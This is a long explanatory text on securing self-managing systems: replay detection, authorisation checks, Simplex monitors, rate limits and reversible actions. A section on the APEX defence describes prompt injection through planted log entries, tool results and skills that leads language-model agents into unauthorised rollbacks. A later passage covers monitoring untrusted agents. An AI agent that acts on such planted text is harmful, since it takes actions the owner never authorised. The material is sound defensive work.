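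Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a way to detect replayed sensor recordings in 2009. The controller adds small, secret random variations to its commands, and in normal operation the sensors show the system's response to them. A recording shows the response to older variations, so it does not match the current ones. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, compare the variations to a nonce, a random number that one computer sends to another to check that the reply is fresh.

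The variations make control less exact. According to Liu and colleagues, the added control cost and the expected rise in the detector's score during a replay both grow in proportion to the signal's variance, so better detection makes control less exact even when there is no attack. In one test on four linked water tanks, Weerakkody and colleagues used a signal that raised the control cost by 30 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

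The shop's manager could similarly make random changes of a per cent or two to the share of requests it sends to each web server. A server's reported load should follow these changes, but it will not if an intruder is replaying last night's figures.

Weerakkody and colleagues say that a detector based on this correlation can separate attacks from faults, but it cannot do so for every fault, since a meter stuck at 90 per cent would also fail the test. A failed test shows that the readings are not live, and the owner still has to find out why.

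Even in theory, random signals cannot reveal every attack. In a linear system, the readings are the sum of the response to the signal and the response to the attack, so an attack that looks like normal operation without the signal still does with it. Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude that test signals do not help against the worst possible attacker, and that a replay is not the worst possible attack. The signals are still useful because many intruders can record telemetry but cannot model the system. Against an intruder who knows the model, Weerakkody and colleagues propose adding components whose behaviour changes in a secret, random way. The intruder disturbs these components too, but cannot calculate what their sensors should show.

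### Reasoning back to a possible cause

Bayesian calculation ranks explanations but does not produce them. Abductive reasoning produces them by looking for assumptions that would explain an observation. *Sustainable Adaptive Security* (Pasquale, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2023) combines abductive reasoning with anomaly detection in a smart-home example, where the door lock accepts commands from devices on the home's wireless network.

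The security system has a logical model of the home, which contains the goal that nobody enters without permission and the assumptions on which that goal depends. For example, it assumes that trusted devices never let an outsider in and that an eight-character network password is strong enough. When an anomaly makes one of these assumptions doubtful, a program called clingo searches for a sequence of events that would violate the goal.

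Suppose an unknown device joins the network. The system cannot determine from its model whether the device is trustworthy, so it asks the tenant whether they recognise it. If they do not, clingo finds a sequence in which the tenant leaves, the door closes, the device signals the lock to open, and an outsider walks in. The system can then block the device from opening the lock. If the device is the tenant's new smart speaker, that rule would only inconvenience the tenant.

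When unknown devices keep appearing, blocking each one leaves the cause in place. The system can trace the problem to the assumption about the password and require a longer password, although an engineer would have to choose the length. In another case, messages to the lock take unusually long, which may mean somebody is intercepting them through a flaw in the lock. The system cannot diagnose the flaw by itself, but it can stop assuming that trusted devices are safe, block all incoming traffic to the lock, and call an engineer to look for the cause.

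Clingo finds sequences of events that are possible but not necessarily likely. It can only combine events that somebody put in the model, and Pasquale and colleagues work through an example but do not measure how often the diagnoses would be correct. The most useful part for the shop is the choice of which question to ask. If a web server contacts an unfamiliar machine abroad, the cause could be a new payment company or an intruder. More measurements of the connection might not show which, but one question to the engineer who wrote the release probably would.

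### A ceiling on detection

For any given telemetry, there is a limit to how well a detector can separate attacks from harmless events. It depends on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that attacks and harmless events give to the same set of observations. The distance is 0 if the two look identical and 1 if they never overlap. Every detector raises an alarm on some set of observations, so

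$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \le d_{TV}$$

*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) gives as a known result from statistics that the share of attacks a detector catches can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of attack and harmless telemetry. If that distance is 0.1 and the owner accepts false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless events, the detector catches at most 11 per cent of attacks. Raising that limit requires different telemetry, whatever the algorithm or amount of training data. At the limit, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 11. Odds of 1 to 20 would become 11 to 20, a probability of about 35 per cent.

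The actual detection rate may be much lower. Suppose the manager can classify visitors only as fast, medium or slow. Among attackers, 30 per cent are fast, 40 per cent medium and 30 per cent slow, while the figures for customers are 20, 40 and 40 per cent. The distance between the two distributions is 0.1. The best detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate flags one in twenty fast visitors and catches 1.5 per cent of attackers. The detection rate could get close to 11 per cent only if the two groups differed in another way, such as one attacker in ten doing something that no customer does.

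*Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026), which is about protecting the data used to train AI models, found a similar gap. At a distance of 0.10 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the limit allows a detection rate of 10.1 per cent, but the best possible test achieved between 0.22 and 0.24 per cent.

The owner can raise the ceiling on detection by collecting evidence that is expensive for attackers to fake. Purchases are one example, because hijacked computers can browse like customers for free but must spend money to buy like them. Many detectors perform far below the ceiling anyway. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI agents write programs that add and remove servers for a simulated service, along with checks to detect when something was wrong. The researchers then changed the environment so that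 some programs failed. Checks written by the coding agent Codex missed 64 per cent of 25 failures. A simple rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number missed 8 per cent and never flagged a program that still worked. None of these failures was an attack, but the records contained evidence of failure that Codex's checks did not use.

### No perfect virus detector

The total variation limit comes from incomplete evidence. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, found a limit that applies even when the detector can read every line of a program. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a possibly altered copy of itself.

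Suppose a perfect detector, $D$, correctly decides whether any program is a virus. An attacker can then write a program that runs $D$ on itself and does the opposite of what the answer implies. If $D$ classifies the program as a virus, the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If $D$ classifies it as harmless, the program infects others. $D$ is wrong either way, so no perfect detector can exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

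Cohen argued that precise detection is also undecidable when a detector watches what programs do instead of reading them, because whether a program's behaviour is legitimate depends on its inputs. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, may compile a new version of itself and so fit his definition of a virus. A manager that installs its own updates on every server in the shop would fit it too, although both programs can be doing legitimate work.

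The proof rules out only a detector that is right about every program. Cohen pointed out that a suitable detector can find any particular virus, although virus writers can also get around any particular detector. He suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch many others, and recording which users had affected each file. To his surprise, none of the systems he examined even recorded who owned a program when somebody else ran it.

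The shop's manager does not have to run every program it receives, so it could accept only repair scripts in a restricted form that it can check completely, such as a list of servers to restart. It would then reject some good repairs along with the bad ones, but it would never have to judge an arbitrary program.

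## Checking that an adaptive action is authorised

The command "Roll back the payment software" looks the same whether the shop's repair agent, a careless engineer or an intruder sends it. To tell these cases apart, the manager has to check where the command came from by verifying its signature. This avoids many false alarms, because the signature's validity doesn't depend on how unusual the action is.

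*Engineering Self-adaptive Authorisation Infrastructures* (Montrieux, de Lemos and Bailey, 2019) distinguishes authorisation, which specifies who may do what, from access control, which enforces it. A policy decision point compares each request with the policy, and a policy enforcement point allows or blocks the request. In the shop, the enforcement point belongs in the program that executes the manager's plans, so that no change can bypass it.

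### One rollback, five checks

Suppose payments begin to fail on Friday evening, and the repair agent asks to replace version 5.2 of the payment software with version 5.1.

The agent identifies itself by signing its request with a private key, a secret number that only it should hold. The enforcement point checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the agent's key made the request and that nobody has altered it since. The request also needs a nonce (a number used only once) or an expiry time. Otherwise an intruder could record a genuine rollback request and send it again later.

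The decision point checks permission by looking for a rule that lets this agent perform this action on this software. The rule can depend on circumstances, which Montrieux and colleagues call dynamic access control. For example, the shop might let the agent roll back the payment software only while more than 5 per cent of payments are failing.

Someone could change a step of the plan after the decision point has approved it, so the approval should include a hash of the plan, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. If the plan restores older software, that software also needs a valid signature from its developers. Versions with known security holes still have valid signatures, and an attacker could plant a diagnosis to get one installed, so the policy should also list versions that are no longer acceptable. The executor must repeat these checks just before it acts, which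 the delayed Enactor in Amazon's October outage did not do.

*Provenance of the evidence.* The agent attaches its reasons: the rate of failed payments and a log entry that lists version 5.2 as the cause. The provenance record identifies the machine that produced each item and, ideally, the source of any text inside it. Chess and colleagues recommend that an element relying on another's information have access to the whole chain of elements that supplied it. They accept that an outside supplier, such as the shop's payment company, may refuse to reveal that chain. Possible substitutes include cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing beyond the fact in question, a person's assurance that a source is reliable, and a contract that lets the shop sue over false information, which may compensate the shop for a wrong rollback but won't prevent one.

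The executor signs a record of each execution, containing the request, the decision, the plan's hash, the evidence and the result. If each record also includes the hash of the previous one, anyone who checks the hashes can detect a change to an old record. An intruder who controls the executor can still sign false new records, and could rebuild the whole chain if it were stored only there. Copies should therefore go to storage that the executor can add to but not edit.

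### Giving a new machine an identity

These checks depend on keys, but a self-managing system keeps adding machines that do not yet have a key from their new owner. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, addressed this problem in its 2021 standards for autonomic networks, whose routers and switches configure themselves. One of these standards, RFC 8995, describes an enrolment method called BRSKI, which protects the network from impostor devices and new devices from joining the wrong network.

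1. The manufacturer installs a certificate in each device, which is a signed statement linking the device's serial number to its public key.
2. The new device finds the registrar, the computer that admits devices to the owner's network, and identifies itself with this certificate.
3. The registrar checks that the owner wants the device and asks the manufacturer's online service for a voucher.
4. The manufacturer's service logs the request and signs a voucher that tells this particular device to trust the owner's network.
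5. The device checks the voucher with a key that the manufacturer built in. It then obtains a second certificate, from the owner's network, for everyday use.

Under a companion standard, RFC 8994, neighbouring devices use their network certificates to set up encrypted channels for management traffic. These channels can keep working when somebody misconfigures the ordinary network.

BRSKI gives the manufacturer some power over equipment it has already sold, since a second-hand buyer may be unable to get a voucher. The certificate also identifies a device but does not show its condition, so an intruder who takes over an enrolled router can use its identity. The shop's rented virtual servers have no manufacturer to vouch for them, so the cloud provider would have to do it.

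### Separate identities for people and their systems

If a repair agent works under an engineer's account, the execution record will name the engineer, who may not have been involved. Fink and Frincke argue that people and the autonomic systems they supervise need separate digital identities. If a system exceeded its authority, the resulting agreement or action would carry the system's own signature, which would help to allocate responsibility and find the bug. Separate identities also let the shop give the agent fewer rights than the engineer, and withdraw the agent's key without locking the engineer out.

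Fink and Frincke also propose reputation accounts, through which owners and other systems would reward or punish an autonomic system for its behaviour. Attackers could also target these accounts, by submitting false complaints or by behaving well until they had earned enough trust. Fink and Frincke don't expect signatures to settle the legal questions. A program cannot be jailed or fired, so a person will still have to answer for its mistakes.

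### Protecting the policy

As with the back door Chess and colleagues described, the manager can block an unauthorised rollback without finding the altered code that requested it, as long as nobody has tampered with the policy. The shop's owner should therefore sign each version of the policy, the decision point should reject unsigned or outdated versions, and neither the web servers nor the repair agent should be able to write to the policy store.

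Chess and colleagues expect that owners will eventually set only high-level policies, from which the system will derive and distribute the detailed rules. This would remove many opportunities for human error, but a single forged high-level policy could then spread to every machine. Chess and colleagues also leave open how to verify that the many policies in a system are compatible and produce the security the owner wants.

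Protecting the policy is harder still when the manager's job includes changing it.

### Access rights that change themselves

An insider already has permission, so checking each request separately may not reveal misuse. *Self-Adaptive Authorization Framework for Policy Based RBAC/ABAC Models* (Bailey, Chadwick and de Lemos, 2011) proposed automating the management of access rights. *Self-Adaptive Federated Authorization Infrastructures*, by the same researchers, describes a working prototype and cites the US Army intelligence analyst who allegedly downloaded a quarter of a million classified documents in 2010. If he was entitled to each document and requested them one at a time, only the number of requests was suspicious.

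Their controller watches for such patterns. A simple trigger might be one person accessing a resource more than five times in a minute. A composite trigger might require several people from different organisations to do so within 30 days. The controller can then remove one person's rights or change the rule for everyone in the same role. It acts only if more offenders than innocent users would lose access.

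Montrieux and colleagues discuss other triggers for a home energy system, such as a login from a continent where none of the residents are, or the deletion of a lot of data in a short time. They also consider an energy company that reads a household's meter more often than billing requires. The company might exceed a fixed limit once, learn where it is and then stay just below it, but its history of readings could still reveal this.

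The University of Kent's *Self-Adaptive Authorization* justifies automatic changes as a quick way to limit damage while people investigate and decide on a permanent response. But a hasty change can also do damage, so the controller needs a way to catch its own mistakes.

### Catching a wrong change

One safeguard is to test a change on a model of everyone's access rights before making it. *Run-time Generation, Transformation, and Verification of Access Control Models for Self-protection* (Bailey, Montrieux and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial of this in a simulation based on a real theft of about 22,000 documents from a chemical company. Four of the eight simulated users, all researchers, took turns downloading far too many documents from an electronic library. The owner had set three constraints: administrators must keep access to everything, there must be at least one administrator,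 and each resource must have at least one person who can use it.

For each of the first two attackers, the controller considered only removing the attacker's roles. By the third attacker, it treated the attack as persistent and considered five changes.

| Possible change | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Remove all the attacker's roles | Passed |
| Remove the researchers' permission to download documents | Passed |
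| Remove everyone's access to the library | Rejected |
| Remove all permissions from the researcher role | Passed |
| Remove all permissions from all roles | Rejected |

Both rejected changes would have locked out the administrator and left the library with no users. If every option had failed, the controller would have left access rights as they were. Checking all five options and making the change took about 45 seconds on average, during which an attacker could download a lot. With only one option, it took 11 to 19 seconds.

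The check allowed a questionable choice. After the fourth attack, the controller removed all permissions from the researcher role, partly because the four attackers outnumbered the three innocent researchers. But three of the attackers had already lost their roles, so the change newly excluded one attacker and three innocent people. Removing the fourth attacker's roles had also passed the check. The broader change did prevent any other researcher from joining the attack, but none of the constraints addressed whether this warranted excluding three innocent people.

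An outsider who had stolen four researchers' passwords could have used the same response to lock out the whole department. Montrieux and colleagues warn that attackers may trick such a system into banning legitimate users, or overwhelm it by forcing constant policy changes. They suggest choosing at random among equally good responses, so an attacker cannot predict the result.

They also propose a slower second check after an urgent response. If somebody deletes many files, the system can suspend the account at once, then study a longer history and the behaviour of similar users. If the deletions were legitimate, it restores the account. Without a way to lift restrictions, the system would gradually lock everyone out. A justified ban may have no effect if the offender is already logged in with the old permissions, so the system must also end or restrict open sessions.

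Another safeguard is to require better evidence before acting. *Self-Adaptive Role-Based Access Control for Business Processes* (2017) describes a method that calculates confidence intervals for aspects of a user's behaviour before demoting that user. It can demote users for accidental as well as malicious misuse.

### A game that people could cheat at

Unlike simulated attackers, real people may change their tactics when a controller responds. In *Evaluating Self-Adaptive Authorisation Infrastructures through Gamification*, Bailey and de Lemos (2018) therefore invited people to play an online game of Snakes and Ladders with deliberate security holes. Over seven months, players created 366 accounts. The controller's responses included doing nothing, warning players, reducing their access and removing it.

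One player lost access 140 seconds into the game, after breaking minor rules six times. Another altered the program to roll a 64 and lost access immediately.

In the three phases when cheating was allowed, the controller detected 1,246 violations and responded to 1,203 of them, or 97 per cent. Doing nothing counted as a response, and was the typical response to the most common violations, so this figure does not measure how much cheating the controller stopped. The controller also missed at least one successful attack in each phase.

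Before those phases, ten people were asked to follow the rules but still caused 50 violations in 269 games by mistake. A controller that banned people at the first violation would have punished these players. Gradual escalation mostly gives them another chance, but it also lets a persistent cheat play for longer. Everyone knew that cheating was part of the experiment, so the results are weak evidence of how often employees misuse their access.

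### The confused deputy

Even if nobody abuses their own access, an attacker may be able to use someone else's. In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. The directory also held the company's billing records. A user who had no right to change those records gave the name of the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

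A technical remedy in Hardy's case is to have the user's request carry the user's own right to write to the file, so that the compiler can use that right instead of its own. This does not help against a false diagnosis planted in a log, because the repair agent, not the attacker, requests the rollback after reading the log entry.

| Check | Result for a rollback based on a planted diagnosis |
|---|---|
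| Identity | Passes, because the repair agent signed the request |
| Permission | Passes, because enough payments are failing, although the attacker is causing the failures |
| Integrity of the plan | Passes, because the plan is unaltered and version 5.1 has a genuine signature |
| Provenance of the evidence | Passes if the record names only the server that wrote the log, but can fail if it also identifies a visitor as the source of the text |
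| Execution record | Accurate and correctly signed |

A rollback can be unwarranted even when every signature is valid. In *Can self-managed systems be trusted?*, McCann, de Lemos and colleagues (2006) similarly distinguish confirming a component's credentials from trusting the system's overall behaviour.

Detailed provenance offers the best chance of stopping this rollback. The policy could let the agent investigate in response to a visitor's text, but not make a change based on that text alone. The agent would need independent evidence, such as a test payment that fails on version 5.2 and succeeds on 5.1. This would delay some genuine repairs, and it would not stop a Yo-Yo attack, where the evidence is a real load that the manager has measured correctly.

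### Checking an agent's action before it takes effect

*APEX* (2026) presents a defence that applies some of these ideas to language-model agents. Before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written, the defence turns the user's request into a contract. The contract lists the actions the request authorises and the sources that may determine their details, but leaves the agent free to decide how to do the work.

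Suppose the owner asks the agent to roll back the payment software to the newest earlier version that passed its tests. The contract would authorise one rollback and require the version number to come from the official test results. If a planted log entry leads the agent to propose version 4.0, the defence looks up the results, finds that only version 5.1 matches the owner's request and blocks the command. The defence also keeps receipts of what each tool returned, which serve as evidence of facts but cannot authorise an action.

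The defence also plants unique markers where untrusted information could enter. An agent that follows the contract should never pass them on, so a marker in a proposed action shows that the agent used information it was not meant to use. After blocking an action, the defence tries to repair it or gives the remaining work to a fresh agent that has not read the planted text.

The researchers tested the defence on six benchmarks, with attacks hidden in tool results, tool descriptions and reusable packages of instructions called skills. These are the results for four of the benchmarks.

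| Benchmark | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, with defence | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 17.0% | 0% | 73.8% | 80.3% |
| ASB-OPI | 59.8% | 0% | 71.2% | 85.1% |
| MCPTox | 36.2% | 0% | 41.3% | 75.5% |
| SkillInject | 28.9% | 0.56% | 83.3% | 78.9% |

No attack succeeded on the other two benchmarks either, or in three further tests where the attacks adapted to defences. But the advantage over simpler methods varied. On AgentDojo, Spotlighting, which helps a model distinguish untrusted text from instructions, stopped all but 0.16 per cent of attacks and let the agent complete more tasks. On ASB-OPI, 51 per cent of attacks succeeded against it.

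Removing the contract check raised the attack success rate on ASB-OPI to 57.6 per cent, almost as high as with no defence, while removing the markers made no difference. On MCPTox, removing either one let some attacks through.

When there was no attack, the defence slightly reduced the share of tasks completed. On AgentDojo, for example, the share fell from 88.7 to 86.6 per cent. Preparing markers and recovering from blocked actions require extra calls to a language model, which increased overhead on MCPTox and SkillInject. On ASB-OPI, the defence used about as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as Spotlighting.

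*APEX* includes a proof that the contract check rejects every unauthorised action, provided that the contract matches what the user meant, the receipts are accurate, and the model chooses correctly when several values fit the contract. The defence does not try to stop harm when the request authorises both the action and the information it is based on. A contract also cannot fully cover a request such as "execute the TODOs in this email", which lets outside text decide what the agent should do.

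The request "Find out why payments are failing and fix it" presents a similar difficulty. If the contract lets the agent choose a rollback based on the logs, a diagnosis planted there can pass the check. If the contract excludes rollbacks, the agent cannot make a repair that the shop may urgently need. The researchers suggest setting explicit limits on who may supply instructions and which actions those instructions can authorise, and asking the user before changing the limits, though on a Friday evening the shop might have to wait for an engineer to answer.

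## Limiting harm whatever its cause

An engineer may take an hour to answer the repair agent's question, and may then answer wrongly. Some engineers therefore design systems to limit the harm a complex or untrusted component can do, whether a bug, a bad policy or an intruder causes it. They don't need to know the cause, but they do have to specify exactly what must never happen.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

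Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting problem. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct, but cannot prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program work through a verified component that allows it to rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items. A quick check then shows whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list. The output is therefore correct even if the fast program is faulty or hostile.

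Commands to an aircraft or a computer network are harder to check, because it may be impossible to tell in time whether a command is right. Sha's solution is to require only that the system can still recover after carrying out the command.

1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state that would follow.
3. The monitor checks whether that state belongs to the recoverable set, which contains every state from which a simple, trusted controller can keep the system safe.
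4. If it does, the system carries out the command, even if the command is a poor one.
5. If it does not, the system rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

In symbols, the command that the system carries out is

$$u = \begin{cases} u_c & \text{if } f(x,u_c,w)\in R \text{ for every } w\in W\\ u_s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $u_c$ the complex controller's command, $u_s$ the simple controller's command and $R$ the recoverable set. The function $f$ gives the next state, and $W$ contains all the disturbances, such as machine failures, that the engineers have allowed for. The engineers must also show that the simple controller keeps the system in $R$ under all of these disturbances. A system that starts in $R$ then stays there, whatever command the complex controller issues.

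Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can fly it stably.

### Keeping six servers live

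Suppose the shop must always have at least six live web servers. The monitor checks once a minute, a new server takes two minutes to start, and at most one server fails per minute. The simple controller never removes a server. It orders replacements until the live servers and those on order total ten.

If the simple controller takes over with eight live servers and none on order, two may fail before the first replacements arrive, leaving six. Eight is therefore the smallest number of live servers from which it can recover with none on order. The monitor must also allow for one failure before its next check, so the manager may reduce the shop to nine servers but not to eight.

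| Live servers | Manager's proposal | Live at the next check, at worst | Lowest number before replacements arrive | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Remove five | 8 | 6 | Allow |
| 10 | Isolate one | 8 | 6 | Allow |
| 10 | Isolate two | 7 | 5 | Reject |
| 10 | Isolate nine | 0 | 0 | Reject |

If an intruder on one server tricked the manager into proposing to isolate the other nine, the monitor would therefore reject the proposal. It would also reject the proposal if a broken detector had caused it, and it does not need to estimate how likely either cause is.

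The monitor also blocks the isolation of two servers that really are infected, so one of them has to stay connected until a replacement has started.

### What the guarantee depends on

Sha lists three conditions: faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the simple controller, the simple controller must run in time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the engineers assumed possible. In the shop, the monitor and simple controller should run on a separate machine, and only they should hold the credentials for removing servers. The University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* applies the same separation within one embedded processor, using virtualisation to run normal software and trusted control software in two separate environments.

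The list of possible disturbances matters just as much. The calculation above allows for only one failure, but if all ten web servers share a flaw, an intruder might disable them within a minute. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) extends the design to some physical failures. It adds a monitor for uncertainty, which can trigger the switch separately from the usual check on the recoverable set, and a simple controller that tolerates more faults. The guarantee still covers only a specified class of failures.

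The monitor also needs accurate sensors. If a server has crashed but its meter still shows it as live, the shop may already have too few working servers. A test purchase on each server would be better evidence that it works than a signal the server sends about itself.

A fallback can fail if its designers did not anticipate how a system would fail. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-data system whenever that system failed to respond successfully. During the October 2025 outage, the system responded with invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate users.

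The limit may also be wrong. A minimum of six servers may be enough on a quiet night, but during a sale the monitor would let the manager cut thirty servers to nine. The owner could make the minimum depend on the number of customers, but the monitor would then rely on a traffic measurement that an attacker can influence.

Simplex suits learned controllers because its guarantee does not depend on how they choose their commands. It is harder to apply to language-model agents because the monitor has to predict what each command will do. The monitor can predict the effect of "isolate server 4" but not of an arbitrary script. The shop would have to restrict the agent to a list of actions whose effects the monitor can calculate.

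The agent should not write the monitor either. In the small experiment by Cao and colleagues, a simple rule based on the success rate caught far more failures than a coding agent's own checks, which supports Sha's preference for simple safeguards.

### Checking plans before execution

Simplex permits any plan that avoids disaster, including slow and expensive ones. A manager can also check in advance which plans are likely to meet its goals. Weyns and Iftikhar combine two kinds of check in ActivFORMS.

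The first takes place before deployment. A model checker, a program that explores the states a model can reach, tests models of the manager's logic, for example to see whether the manager ever gets stuck or fails to carry out a plan it has made. The manager then runs the same models directly, so no programmer can introduce a mistake by translating them into code.

The second check takes place during operation. For each possible configuration, the manager simulates a model of the system many times and counts how often something goes wrong, such as the loss of a message. This is statistical model checking. A standard bound gives a sufficient number of simulations for an estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the model's true probability, with confidence $1-\alpha$:

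$$N = \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a margin of one percentage point and 90 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 15,000 simulations. The software that Weyns and Iftikhar used has a more efficient method, but greater precision still takes much more time. Reducing the margin from five points to one requires 25 times as many simulations under the formula. In their test, the same reduction increased the checking time 24-fold, from 8.4 to 204 milliseconds per configuration.

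Weyns and Iftikhar tested ActivFORMS on a network of 15 battery-powered sensors at a university in Leuven. The manager could choose among 216 configurations and had eight minutes in each cycle to check them. It had to keep the loss of data packets below 10 per cent and use as little energy as possible. They compared ActivFORMS with a network that always transmitted at full power, and with a manager that checked each configuration exhaustively.

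| | Full power, no adaptation | Exhaustive checking | ActivFORMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average packet loss | 2.6% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Average battery charge used (coulombs) | 17.2 | 13.3 | 12.5 |
| Average time to adapt | None | 480 seconds | 37 seconds |

Exhaustive checking gives a more certain answer about each configuration, but it covered only about 8 of the 216 before time ran out. A separate timing test suggests it could have covered still only about 27. Roughly estimating every configuration led to better choices than checking a few exactly.

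A 90 per cent confidence level means that up to about 22 of the 216 estimates may be wrong by more than a point. Since the manager chooses the configuration that uses the fewest resources among those that seem to meet the goal, it is somewhat more likely to choose one whose estimate is too favourable. This mattered little in the test because the average loss was well below 10 per cent.

If the manager cannot find a valid configuration in time, the designer should have it switch to a prepared failsafe one. This matters for the shop because its autoscaler checks the load every fifteen seconds and could not wait 37 seconds for an answer.

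Weyns and Iftikhar state that their guarantees apply to the models. If the telemetry contains false information, the manager may correctly calculate that a harmful plan is best. In the Leuven test, the models were good enough for one real network over 12-hour runs, but nobody tried to mislead the manager.

### Renewing the evidence

Engineers normally collect evidence that a system is safe before they put it into service. When a self-managing system changes its own structure, some of that evidence no longer applies. In *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019) propose that people and the system keep producing new evidence throughout its life.

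They list ten requirements. The system must monitor and measure the uncertainties that affect it, derive new evidence from them, and add this evidence to the argument that it is safe. There must be evidence that the checking tools are reliable, and the checks must not interfere with normal operation. People must be able to audit the results. The hardest requirement for a fast manager is probably to update the safety argument before the system does anything the argument doesn't already cover. For the shop, this would mean checking a new kind of server before sending customers to it.

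Cheng and colleagues point out that checking a system during operation leaves far fewer possible states to examine, because many values that are unknown during development are known once the system is running. A designer might have to consider every combination of software version, workload and number of servers, but a check on Friday evening has to consider only the shop's current combination and a few possible next steps.

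An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is fit for a particular use. In *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017) built two systems that automatically renew part of the evidence in their assurance cases. With their method, ENTRUST, engineers prove what they can before deployment and leave gaps for facts that will be known only later. After each reconfiguration, the system's managing software checks the new configuration and fills in the gaps. It stores every version of the assurance case, so an auditor can find out why the software accepted a configuration.

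One of the two systems was a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors. It had to take at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 metres travelled, using at most 120 joules. If a sensor slowed down and the manager found no suitable configuration within two seconds, the vehicle had to stop. Engineers could prove before the mission that the vehicle would always be able to stop, but whether it would take enough measurements depended on how the sensors performed at sea.

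When two sensors deteriorated, the manager switched to the third and slowed the vehicle to 2.1 metres per second. Calinescu and colleagues calculated that a vehicle with a fixed configuration would have taken only seven measurements per 10 metres. In 30 experiments for each of four vehicle sizes, with randomly chosen costs and energy use, the manager found a suitable configuration whenever one existed.

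The second system traded foreign currency and had the same two-second deadline, after which it had to stop placing orders. Checking its 64 configurations took just under two seconds, and the time grows exponentially with the system's size. A larger system would often miss the deadline and fall back on its failsafe unless it used a faster method.

Stopping is safe for this vehicle and for a trader with old prices, but an attacker could try to trigger it. Someone who kept changing the vehicle's apparent sensor rates might hold it at a standstill. The experiments did not test this. Calinescu and colleagues confirmed that the sensors reported every change accurately, and assumed that the underlying system and its requirements were correct.

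### Limits on speed

A rate limit restricts how much a manager can change in a given time, which gives people a chance to intervene. Suppose the shop's manager may isolate at most two servers in any ten minutes, and an engineer can respond within half an hour. If a faulty detector misleads the manager, it can isolate no more than six servers before the engineer stops it.

After its 2025 outage, AWS announced "velocity control", a limit on capacity removal. The limit would not have corrected the misleading health checks during the outage, but it could have kept more machines serving customers.

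Limits on incoming work can also help a system recover. After engineers restored the DynamoDB database service, another system had to renew its claims, known as leases, on so many physical servers that leases expired before it finished, and each expiry created more work. Engineers slowed the incoming work and restarted selected machines, and the system recovered in a little over an hour. AWS is now improving a mechanism in related systems that slows incoming work based on queue length.

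A rate limit also slows justified actions. If ten of the shop's servers were infected, the manager would need 40 minutes to isolate them all. An intruder who knows the limit could use it as protection by provoking two false isolations and then attacking a third server. The owner could reserve part of the allowance for cases with stronger evidence, or let an engineer raise the limit, but an intruder could exploit either exception by forging that evidence or stealing the engineer's account.

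### Changes that can be undone

The owner can also limit harm by replacing permanent actions with temporary ones.

| Permanent action | Reversible alternative | What the owner still cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a web server | Stop sending it customers and delete it a day later | A day's rent |
| Replace the payment software | Keep the old version and a copy of its data | Payments made since the copy |
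| Delete a database | Make it inaccessible and erase it after 30 days | Lost sales while it is inaccessible |
| Send customer data to another company | None | The recipient may keep the data |

The manager must not be able to shorten these delays, because an intruder who controls it would start by shortening them. A delay is also useless if nobody notices the mistake before the delay ends.

Reversing a change can itself be risky. *Towards Model Co-Evolution Across Self-Adaptation Steps for Combined Safety and Security Analysis* (Witte, Groner and colleagues, 2022) criticises earlier analyses for neglecting the intermediate steps of an adaptation, during which a system may be temporarily vulnerable. If the shop's rollback stops halfway, some servers run the old payment software and others the new, a combination that may be untested. A plan should therefore keep the system safe after every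 step, including each step of a rollback.

Weyns and Iftikhar take similar care when they change the manager itself. An update waits until all parts of the control loop are idle. The software then saves the manager's state, holds incoming signals in a queue, loads the new version and processes the queue. They used this method on the live sensor network to add a limit on delays, and the average delay fell from 18.6 per cent of a communication cycle to almost zero. But the designer has to identify the idle states and write the code that transfers the saved state. An attacker who kept the manager busy might also be able to postpone an urgent update.

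### When a security update stops the machine

Safety engineers try to prevent accidents, and security engineers try to prevent deliberate harm. Their requirements can conflict over software updates. Mugarza Inchausti explains that a safety-critical system needs no updates if engineers have dealt with its hazards correctly and its operating conditions stay the same. But people keep discovering security flaws, and fixing one commonly means shutting down and restarting the system. Menon and Vidalis also cite continual patching as an example of a requirement on which safety and security may seem to conflict.

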